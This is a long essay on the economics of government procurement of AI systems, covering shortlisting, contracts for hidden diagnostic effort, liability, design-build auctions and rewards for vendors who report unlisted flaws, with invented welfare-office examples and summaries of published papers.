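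The reward is worth paying only if the buyer would otherwise have invited many bidders. There must be at least four potential bidders if preparing a bid costs 5% of the most the buyer would pay, seven if it costs 10%, and thirty-three if it costs 20%. A government may not need the reward, since Hu notes that a public agency can bind itself through its procurement rules. The World Bank, for example, publishes its shortlists when it sends out the invitations.

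These models count what vendors spend on bidding, but the buyer also spends money on each bid. Kang and Miller, in *Winning by Default*, estimated a model of government procurement and found that the cost of soliciting, identifying and processing one more bid is large relative to what the extra competition saves. This may help explain why so many government contracts attract few bidders. But they measure savings on the contract price, and a second AI design could be worth having even if it didn't lower that price.

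### Who to ask next

*Procurement Design with Optimal Sequential R&D* (Feng, Lu and Ye, 2018) is closer to the private-cost case. Each supplier knows its research and development cost, which here includes testing and preparing a proposal, but learns the cost of carrying out the contract only after spending that money. The buyer can't see either cost.

Under their rule, the buyer admits suppliers one at a time, starting with the one whose research is cheapest, and continues while the expected reduction in the final cost is at least as large as the next supplier's research cost plus an allowance. The allowance covers the profit the buyer has to leave suppliers so that those with cheap research don't claim it is expensive. The buyer bears the research costs of every supplier it admits, including those that lose.

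The allowance makes the buyer stop sooner. In the invented example, suppose design costs are spread evenly between 2 and 8 and the next vendor's is 5. The allowance for that vendor is 3, so the buyer treats the design as costing 8 and accepts any building cost below 31 instead of 24.5. The chance that the buyer compares the first vendor's design with another falls from 59% to 48%. Secrecy about design costs therefore weakens the threat that secrecy about building costs had restored.

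In *Orchestrating Information Acquisition*, Lu, Ye and Feng study the reverse case, the sale of an expensive asset, such as a power plant, to bidders who have a rough idea of its value and must pay to learn more. A seller that picks its shortlist in one round should rank bidders by their first estimates and keep admitting them while each adds more to expected revenue than the investigation costs. Expected revenue here allows for the profit bidders keep because of their private information. A seller that can admit bidders one at a time should use the same ranking, but decide after each investigation whether another is worth the cost. Lu and colleagues link this to Weitzman's 1979 work on "Pandora's problem", in which a searcher pays to open boxes one by one. The stopping rule in the invented example is a simple case of his solution.

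The best shortlist length depends on how much the bidders still have to learn about the asset's value. Lu and colleagues find that if bidders already know everything about it, the seller should admit only the best one. If they know nothing until they investigate, the seller should fix the number of bidders in advance and charge each an entry fee equal to its expected profit.

By the same reasoning, the buyer in the invented example can recover the vendors' mark-ups. With three vendors in an ordinary auction, the winner makes 15 on average and each vendor has a one in three chance of winning, so each expects to make 5, which is what its design costs. The buyer could therefore stop paying for designs and expect to spend 30 in total. With two vendors, it could stop paying for designs and also charge each vendor 5 to enter, which again brings the expected total to 30. The best number of vendors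 is again two or three, and the losers are paid nothing.

Neither arrangement deals with hidden effort. Lu and colleagues say their model has none, because the seller controls and closely monitors the bidders' investigations. A vendor whose only possible reward is the profit from building the system still has the same motive to guess rather than investigate.

Asking bidders one at a time gained little in Lu and colleagues' simulations. With three bidders, it raised expected revenue from 56.11 to 56.12, and the gain was only 0.16 when they doubled the average size of what bidders learned later. In the invented example, searching among three vendors cuts the buyer's expected cost from 30 to about 26. The results differ because Lu and colleagues' bidders already know most of what matters when they apply, so the first shortlist is nearly always a good one, while the vendors in the invented example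 know nothing about their costs. A vendor that has sold the same AI product to twenty other agencies is like the bidders in the simulations, while one designing a new kind of agent for a ministry is closer to the vendors in the invented example.

### When the losers' money goes into quality

A vendor may have to pay for part of a system's quality before it knows whether it will win the contract. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, study an auction in which the buyer can see each firm's quality and scores it together with the price, and every firm has already paid for some of that quality, whether or not it wins. Their examples of such quality are experience and past performance. An AI vendor's general safety research would also fit, to the extent that a buyer can observe its quality.

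Adding bidders lowers quality in this model, because a firm that is less likely to win invests less. In a simple version, where each extra unit of quality is worth the same to the buyer but costs more than the last, a firm of middling efficiency invests half as much against one rival as it would if it were sure of the contract, and an eighth as much against three. The buyer also pays for the losing bids indirectly, through the price. A firm that spends 5 on each tender before the award and wins one in four has to recover 20 from the one it wins.

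Andreyanov and colleagues find that if the buyer can guess firms' costs fairly well, it should choose one firm in advance and spare the others the expense of competing. If the costs are harder to guess, competition becomes worth the duplicated spending. They also find that, under a mild assumption, a buyer that only limits the number of entrants and then treats them all alike should admit either one firm or all of them.

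This differs from the advice to shortlist two because the second vendor serves a different purpose in each case. Dulleck and colleagues' buyer needs a second vendor to check the first one's design. Andreyanov and colleagues' buyer can observe quality itself, so a second firm offers only another chance of a low cost. A government could reasonably use both approaches, depending on which parts of an AI system it can measure.

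### A market with a handful of vendors

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but much of this theory assumes there are more vendors. Fan and Wolfstetter assume a pool with at least two contractors of every type. The calculation of the sequential buyer's expected cost, 24.5, rests on the assumption that the buyer never runs out of vendors to ask.

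The table gives the expected cost in the invented example when the market is small. The buyer again sees and pays the actual building cost.

| Vendors in the market | Asking two at once | One at a time, able to go back | One at a time, unable to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 30 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| No limit | 30 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

If a buyer asks vendors one at a time and runs out, it will want to return to the cheapest one it turned down. By then, that vendor may have retired the model it offered or committed its engineers to another customer. When there are only two vendors and the buyer cannot return to the first, asking one at a time saves almost nothing.

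Delay can cancel the rest of the saving from asking vendors one at a time. With three vendors, if each extra round of waiting costs the buyer 5, the same as a design, asking two at once is slightly cheaper, even if the sequential buyer adjusts its stopping point to allow for the wait. Lu and colleagues think delay and the trouble of organising several rounds explain why sellers of large assets normally shortlist in a single round. A ministry that needs months to review one safety case will probably find a single round better too.

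These models of shortlisting also assume that the winner delivers. An AI vendor might go out of business, withdraw the product or fall out with the government over how it may be used. A buyer that stopped at the first low cost, as it does in 41% of purchases in the example, would then have only that vendor's design. A buyer that asked three at once would have two other designs and two firms that already know the job. Since asking two or three vendors costs the same in the example, placing even a small value on a reserve makes three the better choice. The reserve depends on the losing vendors' willingness to come back, which the buyer may have to pay for separately.

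I am most wary of entry fees here. A fee that drives off one type of contractor could leave only one bidder out of four developers, while a larger pool would still have plenty. Making losers cover their own costs carries a similar risk, since developers that lose several times in a row may stop applying. A model of a single purchase cannot show this effect. Hu's reward is not an obvious remedy, because with four potential bidders it pays for itself only when bidding is cheap, at around 5% of the buyer's top price.

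Asking two or three developers at once and paying them on a stated condition looks safer than asking them one at a time when a frontier system's hazards are hard to find, even if it costs a little more. Asking one at a time suits smaller purchases, such as a transcription tool with many sellers, where a design takes days and a rejected vendor is easy to replace. If only one developer is willing to bid, the expected cost in the example goes back up to 35, and the buyer has no other design to compare.

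## Design-and-build with one vendor: possible repairs and the record

A buyer with only one willing vendor has to rely on the contract to get the design work done. The prediction that a single vendor will do the minimum assumes that payment cannot depend on how well the system meets the buyer's need. Several economists have relaxed that assumption and proposed contracts that differ according to what the buyer, or a court, can see after delivery.

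### A bonus for visible success

In Bester and Ouyang's model, payment can depend on whether the treatment succeeds. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment can solve only the minor problem, an expensive treatment can solve both, and either can fail by chance. The expert runs a test, which is sometimes wrong, and keeps the result private. The customer cannot see which treatment the expert then supplies, but everyone can see whether the problem went away. The expert has limited liability, so the customer can withhold payment but cannot impose a fine.

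To make sure the vendor provides the expensive treatment, the customer pays a large reward after a success and nothing after a failure. An invented example, with all amounts in millions, shows how large the reward can be. A welfare office's AI agent is equally likely to need light or heavy safeguards, and heavy ones cost the vendor 6 more. Adequate safeguards work nine times in ten, the vendor's test is right four times in five, and a failure costs the office 100.

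If the office wants heavy safeguards in every case, it must pay 33.3 for a success. A vendor whose test pointed to light safeguards thinks they have an 80% chance of being enough. Installing heavy ones instead raises the vendor's chance of being paid by only 18 percentage points, and 18% of 33.3 just covers the extra cost of 6. The office therefore pays 30 on average for safeguards that cost 6.

The office pays much less, 6.75 on average, if it lets the vendor choose the safeguards and pays 8.3 for a success whichever it installs. When the test points to heavy safeguards, installing them raises the vendor's chance of payment by 72 percentage points, which is again worth 6 to the vendor. When the test points to light ones, the vendor has no reason to spend more.

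The office gains about 14 by choosing the second contract, but one purchase in ten ends with light safeguards where heavy ones were needed, because the test was wrong. If the office could see what the vendor installed, it would do better to buy heavy safeguards every time. Bester and Ouyang prove more generally that even the best contract leaves too much undertreatment, because the buyer accepts some to avoid paying the vendor's premium.

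This contract does not pay for design effort, because Bester and Ouyang assume the test is free. If the test costs the vendor 1, a bonus of 8.3 is too small, because the vendor earns 2.75 by testing and 3.75 by installing light safeguards without testing. Raising the bonus to 11.1 makes testing worthwhile again. But if the test costs 2, no single bonus works, because any bonus large enough to stop the vendor from installing light safeguards without testing leads it to install heavy ones without testing instead.

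A success bonus can motivate a single vendor to do real diagnostic work when testing is cheap and failures are easy to see. An office could offer one for the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, for example. A bonus would do little to improve a safeguard against a rare case, because the vendor could collect it long before the case arose.

### A free repair when the buyer is dissatisfied

Sometimes the buyer can tell that a system has failed but cannot prove it. Bester and Dahm study this case in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, and include the hidden, costly effort that Bester and Ouyang leave out. In their model, the buyer can verify which treatment the vendor supplied, but only the buyer knows whether it worked. Payment therefore has to depend on the buyer's report, which may be false.

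Equal profit margins on every treatment remove the motive for dishonest advice but do not reward diagnosis. Bester and Dahm's contract therefore makes the vendor responsible for a wrong guess. If the vendor supplies the cheap treatment and the buyer reports that it failed, the vendor must supply the expensive one at no extra charge.

Suppose light safeguards cost the vendor 3, heavy ones cost 9, and an always accurate test costs 1. The office is again equally likely to need either, and it pays one fixed price for a working system. A vendor that tests first spends 7 on average. If it installs light safeguards without testing, it spends 7.5 on average, because half the time it has to add the heavy ones later. If it always installs heavy safeguards, it spends 9. The vendor therefore tests, and the office has no reason to lie because a false complaint would not lower the price.

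Bester and Dahm prove that some contract of this kind always achieves the best possible outcome if waiting for the second treatment costs nothing. When delay is costly, the contract can fail. Suppose each failure costs the office 10 while it waits for the repair, and the test costs 2.5. Testing has the lowest total cost, at 8.5, compared with 9 for always installing heavy safeguards and 12.5 for starting with light ones. But the vendor doesn't bear the cost of the delay, so it spends 8.5 if it tests and only 7.5 if it starts with light safeguards. It therefore skips the test.

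Taking 2 off the price after a failure would make the vendor test, but the office could then save 2 by falsely reporting a failure. Paying extra for heavy safeguards does not work either, because a premium large enough to stop the vendor from carelessly installing light ones makes it install heavy ones without testing. In the general model, the contract fails when diagnosis has a moderate cost and the buyer has little idea beforehand which treatment it needs.

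Free repair suits faults that an office notices quickly and can put right, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. It is much weaker protection when an agent sends one claimant's file to another, because the vendor can fix the fault but cannot take the file back. Harm of this kind is the delay cost in Bester and Dahm's model, and the vendor has no reason to consider it unless the contract makes the vendor pay for it.

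### Separating the diagnosis from the supply

Bester and Dahm show that a buyer can restore the best outcome, however costly the delay, by hiring one expert to diagnose and another to treat. After a failure, the diagnosing firm receives little and the treating firm receives a lot. This gives the diagnosing firm a reason to be careful, and because the buyer's total bill does not fall, the buyer gains nothing from a false complaint. A ministry could try this by paying an independent evaluator a fee that depends on whether its advice held up.

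The models differ on how much it helps to have different experts diagnose and treat. In Bester and Ouyang's model, this separation always leaves the buyer better off, but it can increase undertreatment if the expert's test is inaccurate and the problem is probably major. Bester and Dahm note that Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that the outcome stays inefficient even with separation, in a model where buyers cannot make payment depend on success at all.

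Separation also requires that a firm can diagnose the need without supplying the system. Bester and Dahm say this works for prescribing and selling drugs, but not for some surgery, where treatment is almost a by-product of diagnosis. With AI, an outside evaluator can study which claims a welfare office must send to a human, but can't find out how a vendor's agent behaves under unusual instructions unless the vendor provides access to it.

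### When the buyer should decide for itself

A buyer can also skip the diagnosis and mandate a treatment. In both models, this is the better choice when the buyer already has a good idea of what it needs. Suppose nine out of ten similar offices turned out to need heavy safeguards. With the costs from the last example, testing first costs 10.9 in total, while ordering heavy safeguards outright costs 9.

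Delegation has to be binding in Bester and Dahm's model. The buyer cannot hear the diagnosis, refuse the treatment and leave without paying, because a vendor that expected this might not recover the cost of its effort. Public buyers often want that freedom, but a design-and-build contract that lets the government cancel after the design stage weakens the vendor's reason to work on the design. A cancellation fee that covers the design work would reduce the vendor's loss, although a vendor that had skipped the work would collect it too.

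An office can therefore mandate the safeguards that earlier purchases have shown to be necessary, and delegate the choice of safeguards only where it depends on the office's own claims, records and staff.

### Damages for a wrong design

Bester and Ouyang's limit on penalties matters because a vendor that risks paying damages has more to lose than a bonus. In *Liability in Markets for Credence Goods*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2017) examine an expert that may both shirk the diagnosis and recommend the wrong treatment. They find that a well-designed liability rule can make both the expert's effort and its choice of treatment efficient. Under a range of rules, the expert chooses the right treatment given its information, provided the profit margins on the two treatments are close enough.

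The rule has to allow for wrong designs that the buyer can't prove were wrong. In the earlier example of four equally likely designs, the vendor could find the right one by spending 3, and a guess was wrong three times in four. If the buyer can always prove that a design was wrong, damages of 4 are enough to make the vendor do the work. If it can prove this for only one wrong design in ten, damages have to be 40, more than the contract price of 25. A clause capping damages at the contract price would work only if the buyer could prove this for at least 16% of wrong designs.

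Honest mistakes also raise the price. If a vendor that does the work still gets the design wrong one time in five, the damages have to rise by more than a third to preserve its incentive to do the work. A careful vendor then expects to pay about 1.1 in damages on each contract, and it will add that sum to its price. A court could excuse vendors that had taken proper care, but it would need evidence of effort, which the buyer lacked in the first place.

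### What sellers did in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter compared liability with other ways of disciplining a seller in what they describe as the first large-scale experiment on credence goods. They had 936 participants trade under 16 sets of rules. Each seller posted one price for a high-quality service and another for a low-quality one. Buyers saw the prices and decided whether to trade without knowing which quality they needed. If a buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned the buyer's need at no cost, chose which quality to provide, and charged one of the two prices.

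The experimenters switched four conditions on and off in every combination.

| Condition | What it meant in the experiment | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to provide sufficient quality | Crucial |
| Verifiability | The seller had to charge the price of the quality it provided | Minor at best |
| Reputation | Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before | Little |
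| Competition | Buyers could choose among several sellers | None without liability, though prices fell and trade rose |

Theory had predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough. Verifiability did less than predicted, so better documentation alone may not solve a buyer's problem. A vendor may supply an accurate list of the safeguards it installed and still have installed too few. Competition lowered prices and maximized the volume of trade, but sellers without liability still often provided insufficient quality.

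The favourable result for liability is harder to apply to AI. The experiment's rules prevented a liable seller from supplying less than the buyer needed, whereas a government has to discover a failure, prove it and collect. The experiment shows that many sellers who know what a buyer needs will supply less if they can. Because it set the cost of diagnosis at zero, it does not measure how hard a seller would work to find out what the buyer needs.

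Reputation may also help a government more than it helped buyers in the laboratory. There, a buyer knew only how a seller had treated it before, whereas public agencies can share records of vendors' past performance. But these records would be most informative about faults that agencies had noticed, so they would do less to discourage a vendor from leaving out rarely needed safeguards.

Sellers also undertreat outside the laboratory. Bester and Ouyang cite Schneider's 2012 field experiment with car mechanics, in which 75% of visits involved serious undertreatment and mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about a third. Garages have reputations to protect and customers who might return, but those pressures evidently did not prevent a good deal of bad diagnosis.

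### Florida's graded designs

Florida's transport department has long bought bridges, roads and buildings through design-build auctions, in which each bidder submits a design and a price. Takahashi (2015), in *Strategic Design under Uncertain Evaluations*, analysed 110 of these auctions from 2000 to 2011. The department shortlisted two to five bidders, about three on average. Several of its employees then scored each design independently, and the department divided each bidder's price by its average score. The bidder with the lowest price per point won a single contract for design and construction.

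Florida's procedure is a hybrid because it includes rival designs, which a purely single-vendor procedure would not have. It also relies on officials who can judge a design, and the buyer in Dulleck and colleagues' model has none. The record shows how well officials judged designs for a familiar product.

Reviewers often disagreed. On one bridge project, two of the five reviewers gave the same design 92 and 68 points out of 100. Reviewers were skilled civil engineers, but they received no extra pay for reviewing, and most did it only once in the period. Contractors told Takahashi that the uncertainty was a substantial concern.

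Price seems to have decided most of the awards. The lowest bidder won 89 of the 110 auctions, while the highest-scoring design won 57. In 51 auctions, the winner had the lowest price but not the highest-scoring design, and the reverse was true in only 19. Design work may still have been rewarded, since a good design can make a project cheaper to build. However, a formula that divides price by score lets a bidder that improves its score by 5% charge only about 5% more without weakening its bid.

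Noisy scores further reduce the reward for good design. Suppose one design is truly 5 points better than another and each reviewer's score typically misses by 8 points. The worse design then scores higher about a third of the time with one reviewer and about a fifth of the time with four. Strong designers therefore win less often than they should, and both strong and weak designers take this into account when they bid.

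Takahashi estimates that this uncertainty raises the expected price of a unit of design quality and makes price and quality less predictable for the buyer. In the version published in 2018, Takahashi attributes these effects mostly to changes in how firms bid. Counting only the times a lucky firm beat a better one would therefore understate the buyer's loss.

As a remedy, Takahashi proposes that firms bid a price per point of design score. Suppose one firm asks 20 million for a design worth 80 points and another asks 21 million for one worth 87.5. The second firm's rate is better, at 0.24 million per point compared with 0.25 million. But if reviewers mistakenly give its design 82 points, it loses under Florida's rule. If the firms had bid rates, the second firm would have won regardless of the reviewers' scores, and the error would have affected only its payment. Takahashi's simulation of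 the switch suggests substantial improvements.

Noisy scores are almost certainly a problem in AI procurement too, and probably a worse one, since civil engineers at least share training in what makes a bridge sound. The proposed remedy is less suited to AI because it depends on scores being right on average. If reviewers consistently prefer a fluent safety document to a thorough one, bidding by the point pays vendors for fluency, and adding reviewers with the same preference does not help.

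### Combined and separate contracts in infrastructure

The traditional alternative to design-and-build is to buy the design first and then invite bids to build it. Makovšek and Bridge (2021), in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, reviewed how the two compare, mostly for roads in advanced economies. They conclude that design-and-build delivers faster, but that it is still unclear whether it performs better in other ways.

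Economic theory had given reasons to expect that it would. A firm that builds its own design has to deal with its own mistakes. In early nineteenth-century Britain, defenders of fixed-price contracts similarly argued that an architect who must name a total price in advance has to think through every detail. This is a serious reply to the claim of minimum effort, and it holds for any design error that makes construction more expensive, but not for one that leaves the building cost unchanged and harms only the public, as a missing AI safeguard usually would.

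Makovšek and Bridge find that combining the contracts does not clearly reduce renegotiation, especially on larger and more complex projects. They think an important cause is that public clients cannot specify their full needs in advance. An AI buyer has the same difficulty, so it should not expect a single contract to prevent later renegotiation.

They also find that contracts demanding high certainty about cost and delivery date carry a disproportionate premium, even when nobody renegotiates them. Design-and-build contracts usually demand this certainty. In a survey of American highway projects that they cite, between 85% and 91% of design-and-build contracts paid a lump sum, while 93% of traditional contracts paid for measured quantities of work. A lump-sum bidder must price problems it cannot yet see. If an AI vendor thinks that unknown safeguards might cost either nothing or 20 million,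 it could reasonably add 14 million to its bid, and the government would pay that even if the safeguards cost nothing.

The premium is easy to overlook because, as Makovšek and Bridge observe, officials can measure a cost overrun quite easily but find it much harder to tell whether a project was expensive to begin with. A fixed-price project may therefore look successful because it stayed within a budget that was too high. Their evidence covers cost, time and renegotiation, so it does not directly measure how much design work the vendors did.

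Infrastructure buyers have developed other contracts for very uncertain projects. In early contractor involvement, the client engages a few contractors to work alongside the designers before a competition for the main contract. In alliancing, the client and contractor agree a target cost, share savings and overruns, and open their accounts to each other. With open accounts, an AI buyer could see how many hours of testing it had paid for, but not whether the vendor had used them well. A vendor that shares in any savings would also still have some reason to cut testing short.

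### After the vendor hands over the system

Infrastructure contracts that pay in full on completion give a government less protection when it uses them for AI. A road stays more or less as the contractor built it, so an inspector can drill into the surface five years later, measure its thickness, and compare the result with the contract. But a government usually reaches an advanced AI model through the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change the model remotely after acceptance.

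Some safeguards also have running costs. Suppose human review of an agent's riskier decisions costs the vendor half a million a month, and skipping it creates a 2% chance each month of a failure that the office can prove. A vendor already paid in full saves money by quietly ending the review, unless each proven failure costs it at least 25 million. An office that pays monthly can make part of the fee depend on evidence that the review took place, which is far easier to verify than whether the whole design was right.

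Changes to the model also make a failure harder to trace. If an agent fails in its second year, the cause may be the original design, a later update, or a change the office made to its own records, and the vendor holds most of the evidence. A success bonus or liability clause therefore depends on a record of which version was running and what the vendor had changed. For important uses, the office should also have the right to keep an old version available for testing. Requiring the vendor to report changes to the model would help, though the office would still have to judge what each change meant.

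The same flexibility makes free repair more practical than it is for a bridge. A vendor can sometimes correct a hosted agent within hours and for all its customers at once, which shortens the delay that undermines Bester and Dahm's contract. A government with only one willing vendor can make good use of free repair for errors that are frequent, visible and reversible. For rare and serious errors, even a quick repair comes after the harm, so the buyer needs a way to learn of the flaw before the system goes into use.

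## Auctions that reward vendors for reporting flaws nobody listed

Vendors who study a buyer's plan before bidding sometimes find flaws that the buyer missed. The buyer may suspect that its plan has such a flaw, but it cannot write a requirement about a flaw it cannot describe.

The models so far assumed that the buyer could not recognise the right design even when a vendor presented it. The main papers in this section assume that a flaw is hard to find but obvious to any expert once someone points it out, so the buyer can pay vendors for reporting flaws.

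### Why a vendor keeps quiet

In an invented example, with all amounts in millions, a welfare office publishes its plan for an AI benefits agent. The agent would read claimants' letters while it has access to everyone's records, so a cleverly worded letter could make it release another person's file. If nobody fixes this flaw, it will cost the office 12. Fixing it costs 2 before anyone signs a contract and 6 afterwards, because by then both sides have built other work around the plan.

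The office runs a price-only auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. A vendor's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it normally bids its cost. Vendor A can build the system for 20 and vendor B for 22.

Suppose only A has spotted the flaw. If A reports it, the office corrects the plan, both vendors' costs rise by 2, and A wins at 24 with a profit of 2. If A keeps quiet, it wins at 22, again with a profit of 2, and then tells the office about the flaw. The repair is worth 12 to the office and now costs 6, which leaves 6 to bargain over. If they split that equally, the office pays 9 for the repair and A earns another 3. Keeping quiet until it has won therefore raises A's total profit from 2 to 5.

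Vendor A cannot simply sell its discovery before the auction. To prove the flaw exists, it has to say what the flaw is, and then the office has no need to pay. The office also cannot credibly refuse to renegotiate later, because by then both sides gain from the repair.

Herweg and Schmidt (2018), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, show that a vendor's silence about a flaw it has seen causes three kinds of waste. Repairing the flaw late costs more than repairing it early. The vendor can underbid a more efficient rival because it expects to profit from the repair. If it loses anyway, the winner builds the flawed plan without knowing about the problem.

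The table shows all three in the invented example. The office's cost includes any harm from the flaw. The last column previews the remedy that Herweg and Schmidt propose.

| Who has spotted the flaw | What happens in a price-only auction | Cost to the office | Cost if the office rewards reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cost 20, rival's cost 22) | A wins and renegotiates | 31 | 27 |
| B (cost 22, rival's cost 20) | B bids 19, wins and renegotiates | 29 | 27 |
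| B (cost 25, rival's cost 20) | B bids 22 and loses, and the flaw stays | 34 | 30 |

If both vendors have spotted the flaw, each lowers its bid by the profit it expects from the repair. With costs of 20 and 22, they bid 17 and 19, so A wins at 19 and later collects 9 for the repair. A makes a profit of 2, the same as if it had reported the flaw, but the office pays 28 instead of 24. The additional 4 is the extra cost of repairing late. Neither vendor can be sure the other has seen the flaw, so both still prefer to keep quiet.

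### Evidence from construction

Herweg and Schmidt admit that the evidence that contractors deliberately stay silent about flaws is mostly anecdotal, since a contractor that confessed to it would be in legal trouble. Representatives of Bavarian construction companies told Schmidt privately that design flaws were the only thing that interested them in a public project, because competition removed the profit from everything else.

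During the Big Dig, Boston's highway tunnel project, more than 3,200 design flaws led to renegotiation and added $1.1 billion in costs. For one contract, the project's managers expected to pay about $260 million and were delighted by a low bid of $218 million. The price later rose by $128 million. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the bidder knew about the flaws when it bid.

The plans for Berlin's new airport made several escalators two feet too short. The builder pointed this out after winning the contract and asked for a high price to fix it. The airport company accused the builder of withholding the information and refused to pay. The builder installed the escalators as planned, and the airport had to add three steps to reach the floor.

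Late changes are expensive even when nobody has behaved badly. Herweg and Schmidt cite an estimate from California highway contracts that each dollar of changes led to between 55 cents and about two dollars in extra costs, such as those from disrupted work and disputes.

### Paying for a flaw that only one vendor reports

Herweg and Schmidt first solve an easier problem in which everyone knows the list of possible flaws and what each would cost, but only the vendors know which ones they have seen. The buyer asks each vendor for its building cost and the flaws it has noticed. The rules must produce the best design the reports allow, give the work to the cheapest vendor, and leave no vendor with a loss. They must also make honesty each vendor's best choice whatever its rival has reported, so the result doesn't depend on what the vendors believe about each other.

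The solution (the "direct mechanism") handles flaws and prices separately. A vendor that alone reports a flaw receives the profit it could have made by hiding it, winning the contract and renegotiating:

reward = (1 − α)(*v* − *c* − *x*).

Here *v* is the harm if the flaw stays, *c* is the cost of an early repair, *x* is the extra cost of a late one, and α is the buyer's share of any gain from bargaining. In the invented example, the reward is ½ × (12 − 2 − 4) = 3. The vendor receives this reward even if it loses the contract. The cheapest vendor then builds the corrected design at the price its rival would have needed.

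If two or more vendors report the same flaw, none of them is paid for it. A vendor could not have profited from hiding a flaw that a rival reported, so the buyer has no lost profit to compensate. This rule is the opposite of paying vendors when their designs agree.

The buyer can pay a smaller reward when vendors have identical building costs. If nobody reports a flaw, it can pick the winner at random, so each of two vendors has only an even chance of profiting from silence and will accept half the reward. When costs differ, the vendor with the lowest cost knows it will win and needs the full reward to report a flaw. Herweg and Schmidt prove that no cheaper scheme gives the same guarantee.

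A buyer with a list of possible flaws could look for them itself, so this solution is of little practical use. Herweg and Schmidt therefore turn it into a two-stage auction that needs no list:

1. The buyer publishes its plan and invites vendors to report flaws in sealed envelopes to an independent arbitrator.
2. The arbitrator checks each reported flaw, estimates the three costs in the formula and awards the rewards.
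3. The buyer corrects the plan and holds a sealed auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

A vendor that hides a flaw can still try to renegotiate after winning, but it gains nothing by waiting. In the first row of the table, A now receives 3 for its report and 2 from the contract, the same total of 5 it would have made by keeping quiet. The office saves the 4 that a late repair would have wasted.

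The arbitrator matters because a buyer that has already learned of a flaw does not want to pay for the information. Herweg and Schmidt suggest that a buyer that often purchases similar projects could do without an arbitrator, since vendors would stop reporting flaws if the buyer broke its promise to pay. The two-stage auction remains the central result in the version published in *Management Science* (Herweg and Schmidt 2020).

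The arbitrator's estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average and vendors don't mind risk. A consistent error does more damage. If the arbitrator in the example usually awards 2 instead of 3, A does better by hiding the flaw, because A is sure to win the contract. B, with a cost of 22, would still report the flaw, since it would earn only 1 by hiding it. When rewards are too low, the strongest bidder is therefore the first to stop reporting flaws. The buyer also has to estimate its own bargaining power, and the reward will be too small if that estimate is too high.

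Vendors could collude by dividing the flaws among themselves so that no two report the same one. But a vendor would have to tell its rival what it has found, and the rival could then threaten to report the flaw as well unless it gets a share of the reward.

### Paying vendors to look for flaws

So far the vendors have noticed flaws without trying. Suppose instead that the flaw is present in half of all such plans, and that a vendor can find it for certain by spending 2. If its rival isn't looking, a reward of 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than the search costs, so the vendor doesn't look either. Yet the search would be worth 5 on average, because an early repair saves 10 whenever the flaw is there.

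Herweg and Schmidt propose that when only one vendor reports a flaw, the buyer should pay that vendor the full gain from an early repair, *v* − *c*, which is 10 here. Each vendor then has the right incentive to search, provided it can predict how hard its rival will look. The buyer also no longer needs to estimate its bargaining power.

This can be expensive. With building costs of 20 and 22, the office pays 24 for the corrected system and 10 for the report, or 34 in total. If nobody had found the flaw, the total would also have been 34, with 22 for the system and 12 in harm. The vendor that reports the flaw keeps the whole gain, and the office benefits only if both vendors find it, because it then pays neither for the report. A ministry that counts harm to claimants as well as its own costs might still accept this, but a budget office probably wouldn't like it. A reward between 3 and 10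 would leave the office part of the gain, but vendors would search less.

### Negotiating with one vendor instead

The earlier paper *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2017) considers a buyer that cannot use such an auction. The buyer must choose between competition, through a price-only auction, and early information, through negotiation with one vendor chosen in advance. It could avoid this choice by scoring bids on both design and price, but to write the scoring rule it would have to describe the main features of every possible improvement.

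A vendor that negotiates alone has a reason to report a flaw early. It faces no competition before or after signing, so delay gives it no advantage and shrinks the gain it shares with the government. In the invented example, if the two sides have equal bargaining power, the vendor gets 5 from an early repair and 3 from a late one.

The buyer gives up competition to get this openness. Suppose a sound system is worth 40 to the office, each vendor can build the flawed plan for 20, and each is almost certain to notice the flaw. In an auction, the vendors compete away nearly all their profit, and the office keeps about 14 after the costly late repair. In a negotiation, the two sides share 18, so the office does better only if it can secure more than 78% of the total. If a late repair wasted 8 instead of 4, a 56% share would be enough. Herweg and Schmidt find more generally that negotiation is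 better when improvements matter a lot, renegotiation is costly and the buyer has strong bargaining power.

Private builders often negotiate with a single supplier. In Northern California data cited in the paper, 43% of private construction contracts were awarded this way and 18% through open tenders.

A vendor in a negotiation also has more reason to look for improvements than any single bidder in an auction, although several bidders give the buyer more chances that one will find something. The model by Dulleck and colleagues predicts that a single vendor under a design-and-build contract will do the minimum. The predictions differ because Herweg and Schmidt's buyer, unlike the one in that model, sees that an improvement is real once the vendor explains it, and pays more for it. A government could face both situations in one purchase, with obvious flaws that a vendor will offer to fix and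 subtle ones that it has no reason to look for.

### Bidding when rivals have thought of different things

Herweg and Schmidt assume that a repair costs every vendor the same. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) drop this assumption and study vendors that have each thought of different things.

They define unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A builder that lacks information may wonder whether there is an unexploded bomb under a site, while an unaware builder has never thought of bombs. Telling the unaware builder that there "may or may not" be a bomb gives it no information, because that is true of every site. But the builder can now ask about bombs and price the risk.

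Pram and Schipper's model orders levels of awareness from those that cover few considerations to those that cover many. At each level, a vendor's description of its costs includes only the considerations from that level. Moving down a level removes considerations from the description without changing the rest. A vendor can therefore overlook a consideration, but it cannot be wrong about those it has thought of. The "pooled" level combines every consideration that any vendor has mentioned.

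An ordinary auction makes poor use of this scattered awareness. Suppose vendor A prices access controls at 8 and logging at 6, for a total of 14. Vendor B prices logging at 5 and human review at 10, for a total of 15. A would win, and the office would get a system without human review. (These figures are invented too.)

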